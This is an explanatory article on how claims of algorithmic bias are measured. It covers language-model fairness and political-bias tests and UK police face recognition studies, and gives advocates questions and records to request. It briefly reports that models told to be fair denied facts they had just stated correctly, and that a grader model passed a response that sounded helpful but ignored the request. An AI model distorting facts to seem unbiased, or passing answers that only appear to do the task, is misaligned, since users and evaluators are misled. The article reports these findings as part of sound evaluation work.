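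The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely more than 0.75 on the new ones. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually reduced its difference awareness. For example, a model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it after being told to be fair.

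Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as which groups the law treats differently, and the criticism is hard to answer for those sets. The other four depend on values. In one, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit certain groups into an occupation, and "yes" is scored as correct for underrepresented groups. A model could fail that set because it lacked information about which groups are underrepresented or because its answers reflected opposition to affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values, and advise against averaging the eight scores.

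### Tests of political bias

People also accuse language models of favoring one side in politics. The same questions apply here, with political viewpoints or the people who hold them as the groups. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports.

Anthropic tests models with pairs of requests on one topic from opposing perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then for the opposite argument. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. A model grades whether both responses are equally deep and engaged. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s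 wokeness* reports that in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

This score assumes the equal performance conception of bias, because it compares the quality of help each side gets. Like other measures of a gap, it could give a good score to two equally poor essays. Anthropic also scores refusals, which could show whether wrongful refusals fall mainly on one side. A third score, for whether responses acknowledge opposing perspectives, concerns the representation of viewpoints within one answer.

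The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the test uses about 500 prompts that cover 100 topics from five political perspectives each, and a model checks the answers for five faults.

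| Fault | Nearest conception |
|---|---|
| Covering one side more fully when several views deserve space | Representation of viewpoints |
| Dismissing the user's view | Equal performance, if the test compares users on each side |
| Refusing without good reason | Well-distributed error, if the test compares refusals on each side |
| Giving political opinions as the model's own | None |
| Amplifying the user's charged language | None |

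The last two would be faults even if a model did them equally often for the left and the right. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It also reports 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in OpenAI's earlier models. A single average like this doesn't show which side fares worse, and it can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages because the two companies measure different things.

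Both tests require someone to decide which topics have two sides that deserve equal treatment, a choice much like that of a reference share. Equal help is a good standard for arguments about tax rates. But if one of the two requests is for an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism, equal help means writing persuasive misinformation, so a model should treat the requests differently.

Another approach is to ask users. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral responses. Asking users is a good way to find out whether people on both sides will trust a model, but users who are wrong about the facts may see an accurate answer as slanted.

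## How can an advocate tell which conception a claim relies on?

Advocates for people affected by an AI system rarely see its confusion matrix. They usually have a sentence from a press release or news story, such as "the tool has no significant bias", and must work out whether it addresses their complaint. The quickest way to start is to ask what was counted. A count of people points to representation, a count of correct answers to equal performance, and a count of one kind of mistake to well-distributed error.

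### Seven questions to ask

An advocate can use questions 1 to 3 to identify the conception a claim relies on, and questions 4 to 6 to test how much its figure shows. Question 7 helps when a claim contains no figure.

1. Does the figure count people, correct answers or particular mistakes? "Four in five results are right" counts correct answers. "It wrongly accused 100 of us" counts mistakes.
2. Does it need ground truth? Ethnic minority people were 24% of those South Wales Police selected for face checks in 2025 but about 7% of the population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Anyone can make this comparison without knowing whether a single check was right, so it is a claim about representation.
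3. What is the denominator? Essex Police define their "true recognition rate" as the number of correct alerts divided by the number of times people on a watchlist walk past the camera. Someone who walks past five times counts five times.
4. What is the reference group? The South Wales figure uses the whole population. A police officer might prefer to compare with the people on the street that day, and a critic might reply that police chose the street.
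5. Is the gap a ratio or a difference? Either can mislead alone, so ask for both groups' rates.
6. At what threshold, and on how many people? For rare mistakes, also ask how many mistakes there were, because a test of thousands can produce only one or two.
7. What change would satisfy the claimant? Suppose a campaigner calls a police camera racist. If equal rates of false alerts would satisfy her, her complaint is about well-distributed error. If she would still object because the police park the camera in Black neighborhoods, it is about representation. If no camera would be acceptable to her, none of the three conceptions captures her complaint.

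The table applies the questions to some common phrases.

| Phrase | Conception | Likely measure | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained on diverse data" | Representation, in the data | Groups' shares of the training records | The reference shares, and how well the system works for each group |
| "Equally accurate for everyone" | Equal performance | Accuracy, or the share of true cases found | Which mistakes each group suffers |
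| "Passed a bias audit" | Unclear, but representation for New York City's hiring audits | Impact ratio | The measure, the pass mark, the groups and the number of versions tested |
| "A tenth of residents but a third of those flagged" | Representation, in selections | Share of flagged people minus a reference share | Why residents are the right reference, and how many flags were right |
| "Innocent people in our group are twice as likely to get flagged" | Well-distributed error | False positive rate | Both rates, and how anyone established innocence |
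| "Most flags on our group are wrong" | Well-distributed error | False discovery rate | The same figure for other groups |
| "A high score means the same for everyone" | Equal performance | Calibration or positive predictive value | What the score predicts, and which groups somebody checked |
| "No statistically significant bias" | Unclear | Any gap that could be due to chance | The measure, the size of the gap, the threshold and the number of people |
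| "A human checks every result" | None | None | How often checkers reject a result for each group, and how often they are right |

### A test of the UK police's face search tool

UK police forces compare unknown faces, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec's software can list the candidates whose similarity to the searched face exceeds a threshold. Officers then compare the faces by eye.

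The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 police photographs. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any candidate above the threshold was therefore a false positive.

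| Threshold | True matches found: Asian / white / Black | False positives: Asian / white / Black | False positives: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% / 91.3% / 86.9% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% / 96.9% / 96.8% | 0.2% / 0.0% / 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% / 98.7% / 99.2% | 4.0% / 0.04% / 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100% / 99.1% / 99.5% | 18.6% / 2.4% / 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 100% / 99.7% / 99.8% | 43.7% / 11.6% / 51.0% | 71.6% |

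The threshold determines which kind of bias the tool shows. At 0.90 it had no false positives to distribute unfairly, but it found Asian people 11 percentage points more often than Black people. At 0.80 it found all three groups about equally often, but almost all its false positives came from searches for Asian and Black people. The claim that the tool is equally good at finding everyone and the claim that it is biased against Black people could both describe the 0.80 row.

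The false positive rate for Black women counts only searches for Black women who are not in the database, and is the share of those searches that return someone anyway. As the National Physical Laboratory points out, this mistake harms the person in the database whom police may now investigate, not the person in the searched photograph. The two usually belong to the same group.

These rates can't be carried over to real searches, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and the real database is about a hundred times larger, which creates more chances of a wrong match. Poor images can also change the size of the gap. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight face recognition systems on artificial faces. On CCTV-style images, false matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South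 Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and very rare for European ones. Tests on real photographs confirmed the direction of the bias but not its exact size.

### The figure of "100 times"

Two versions of this figure circulate. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from a parliamentary committee to the home secretary, gave them as 100 times as frequent for Asian faces as for white ones. Both figures come from the 0.80 row. The first is 9.9% divided by 0.1%, and the second is 4.0% divided by 0.04%.

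Both are claims about well-distributed error, and the arithmetic is right, but both divide by a tiny number, the false match rate of 0.04% for white volunteers. White people were 168 of the 401 volunteers, so they probably accounted for about 1,600 of the 3,914 searches. Since 0.04% of those is less than one search, the laboratory presumably averaged the rates of individual volunteers. It gives a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself, as one would expect if a single white volunteer had a false match. A second such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio, and with none, the ratio could not have been calculated.

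The gap itself is real. The rate for Black volunteers has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 8.4%. The one false match among white volunteers is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 0.2%. Even the lowest plausible rate for Black people is about 12 times the highest plausible rate for white people. An advocate could safely say "many times more often" and quote the two rates.

The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio between Black and white volunteers from about 140 to about 4, but increases the difference from 5.5 to 39 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the tool had become much fairer, even though half of the searches for Black people would now produce a wrong candidate.

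### Whose photographs the police search for

Who appears on the candidate lists depends on whom the police are looking for as well as on the false positive rates. The National Physical Laboratory calculated the make-up of the top candidates for three sets of searches. The table converts the laboratory's results into people per 1,000 searches in which the person sought is not in the database, at a threshold of 0.70.

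| Whom police search for | Wrong top candidates | Black women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 340 | 126 | 41 | 14 |
| In proportion to the population | 150 | 23 | 8 | 24 |
| In proportion to arrests | 130 | 12 | 21 | 38 |

The software is the same in every row, but the number of Black women it wrongly puts first falls from 126 to 12. The laboratory concludes that the choice of searches can affect equity more than bias in the algorithm does.

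That is true, but it doesn't excuse the algorithm's errors. White men were 69% of the people arrested in the figures the laboratory used, but are only 29% of the wrong candidates in the last row. Black women were 1% of the people arrested, but are 9% of the wrong candidates. Unlike a real collection of custody photographs, the test database contained equal numbers of photographs from each group, so the real shares of wrong candidates could be quite different.

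A representation claim about these lists requires a reference share, and several are possible. Black people are 25% of the wrong candidates in the last row, compared with 4% of the population of England and Wales and about 10% of the people in the arrest figures. The comparison with 4% combines the effects of policing and software, while the comparison with 10% comes closer to isolating the software's effect.

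### Raising and restoring the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The council acknowledged in its own documents that this significantly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The council reversed its order the following month.

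The 56% and 14% are selection rates. They count searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so they don't measure how many useful leads the police lost. At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have removed results from about 10,500. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. If real searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads would have been the wrong people. But true matches from blurry CCTV images get lower scores, so the police may also have lost many good leads. They could have found out by following up a random sample of the lost results.

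Few outsiders could have raised this at the time. The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024 and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a written parliamentary answer by the policing minister Sarah Jones (2026). The public got the results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had found out only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

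### What officials said about the results

The Home Office said the tool was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It thereby conceded a problem with well-distributed error but did not specify the groups, the rates or the threshold. The word "limited" is hard to justify because the same sentence refers to the setting police use.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell reporters what that setting was. But the Home Office said that at this setting the tool finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, overall performance was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher only at lower thresholds. If the Home Office relied on the same test, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the false positive rates were most unequal.

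The 99% figure measures correct answers across all groups combined, so it isn't a claim about bias under any of the three conceptions. It also covers only searches for people who are in the database. A person can be wrongly flagged only when officers are searching for someone else, and the searches that matter most for false positives are those for people who aren't in the database.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia had "no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the algorithm claims only that there are settings at which its performance does not vary significantly between groups. This was already true of the old software for false positives, because it produced none at a setting of 0.90. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to use the settings described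 in the *Summary*.

A gap can also be statistically insignificant without being small. The National Physical Laboratory accepts three senses of "equitable": performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation isn't statistically significant, or it makes no practical difference to the people affected. At 0.90 the old software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so this seven-point gap would count as equitable in the second sense. With fewer volunteers, even larger gaps would count. The third sense is the most useful to the people affected, but somebody has to decide what makes a practical difference.

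### The inspectorate's report of November 2026

The Home Office's main defense was that trained officers check every match. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its findings could neither support nor refute this. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, the police watchdog, then examined how forces used the algorithm's results.

Its November 2026 report found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and others checked too little before acting on one. In a few cases, heavy reliance on a match led to inappropriate action. Inspectors also found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

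These findings weaken the defense, but they don't show how often human checks fail or whether they fail more often for some groups. Measuring that would require following matches from the search to the end of the investigation. According to the software vendor CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The 74% is another selection rate, and it doesn't show how many of the matches were right.

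A week before the report, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition and for an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body would have to decide which of these rates to set standards for.

### Why Essex Police paused live facial recognition

Live facial recognition scans passers-by and alerts officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. Essex Police paused its use after a study in which University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth open *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* by reporting that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people. A reader might take this to mean that the cameras more often mistook innocent Black people for suspects.

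The significant difference was in the true positive rate, which was higher for Black people. If a Black person and a white person were both on the watchlist, the system was more likely to recognize the Black person. It also recognized men more often than women. In the police database test at 0.90, by contrast, the software found Black people least often, so the same complaint of "racial bias in recognition" referred to opposite gaps in the two products.

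By the standard of equal performance, the Essex system worked better on Black people. Whether anyone bears an unfair burden depends on how one views a missed suspect. A wanted white person is more likely to walk past unnoticed, which is unfair to a Black person wanted for the same offense and may endanger the white person's future victims.

The study also recorded six false positives, four of them involving Black participants. Black people made up 24% of the observations (536 of 2,251), according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the mistakes were independent and unrelated to race, the chance that four or more of the six would involve Black participants would be about 3%. But the actors walked past repeatedly, so one person who resembled someone on the watchlist could have caused several of the mistakes. The researchers reasonably called the finding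 "suggestive rather than conclusive". Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) goes too far in the other direction by stating that neither of its two studies found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

The National Physical Laboratory, which carried out the second study, found that the system recognized 89% of people on the watchlist at the threshold Essex uses, while the Cambridge researchers had found 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory's rates were 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. It did not consider this difference statistically significant, but the Cambridge study found a racial difference in the same direction. Essex's data ethics committee advised the force to ask both teams why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

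Essex Police also took advice on lowering the threshold from 55 to 51. It said this would have gained 1.7% in identifications while "increasing the proportion of false alarms by .23%", without a stated denominator. If the increase is 0.23% of all faces scanned, it would mean about 800 more false alerts for every 353,000 faces, but if it is 0.23% of the previous number of false alerts, it would mean hardly any more.

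### Answering a different complaint

The most common error in these disputes is to answer a claim under one conception of bias with evidence under another. For example, Essex Police paused its live facial recognition scans after a finding about who gets correctly recognized, then resumed them in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That is good news for innocent passers-by, but the number of false matches does not measure who gets correctly recognized.

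The Home Office made a similar substitution when it presented a 99% success rate alongside a finding about false positives. Northpointe had done much the same when it responded to ProPublica's error rates by citing COMPAS's predictive values.

Critics make this error too. The South Wales figures of 24% and 7% may show that officers choose unfairly whom to check, but they don't show that the software misidentifies anyone. Evidence that the software is accurate also doesn't resolve complaints about where police use it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that the location and extent of live scanning can harm marginalized communities even if the technology is unbiased. London's Metropolitan Police says its algorithm has settings with no significant differences between groups, but that doesn't address a resident's objection that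 the vans are always in her neighborhood.

An advocate can avoid getting an answer about a different measure by asking for the one the complaint relies on. If the complaint is that innocent Black people get flagged more often, the reply should contain the false positive rate for each group at the threshold in use. If the organization prefers another measure, it can explain why after giving those rates.

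### Records to request

Essex Police (2026) list the evidence behind their equality impact assessment, which makes a useful model for a request. It includes US government test results for the supplier's algorithm, the Cambridge study and an internal review of a false alert on 19 October 2024. An advocate who wants to check a claim under any of the three conceptions should ask for:

- True and false positives and negatives for each group, including combinations such as Black women, at the threshold in use. If the organization never checks unflagged cases, ask it to investigate a random sample.
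- The current threshold, every past change to it and the reasons for each change.
- The number of people, searches and mistakes behind each rate, and the kind of images or records the evaluators used.
- The name and version of the software they tested. Biometric Update reports criticism of Essex Police for planning to use a threshold taken from a test of a different company's algorithm.
- The make-up of the database or watchlist, of the people searched for or scanned, and of the places where the system operates. Essex Police do not routinely collect demographic data on their watchlists, so an advocate may have to ask for a special count.
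- What human reviewers decided about each match, and how many people police wrongly questioned, stopped or arrested, by group.
- All evaluations, including drafts and unfavorable ones, with the dates on which the organization received them.

A narrow question is harder to deflect than a request for "information about bias". An advocate could ask, for example, "How many searches did you test for Black women who were not in the database, and in what share of them did the software return a candidate at your current threshold?"

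### How well people understand the measures

Readers may misunderstand even a precise answer. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha and colleagues (2020) tested how well members of the public understood demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. People with more education tended to understand the rules better, and those who understood a rule better tended to like it less. Some of the public support for demographic parity in other surveys may therefore come from people who misunderstood it.

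Professional experience does not reliably prevent mistakes, either by human-resources employees reading a fairness dashboard or by the police investigators who treated a match as evidence.

Answers to opinion surveys can be ambiguous in a similar way. The ICO asked people what mattered most in regulating police face recognition, and 53% named accuracy while 33% named safeguards against bias (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Someone who wants "accuracy" may want the police to find more suspects or to bother fewer innocent people, and changing the threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

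Advocates can avoid some of this confusion by describing searches and people instead of naming a metric. At the 0.80 threshold, for instance, searching for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a wrong candidate about once in 10 searches, compared with about once in 1,000 for a white woman.
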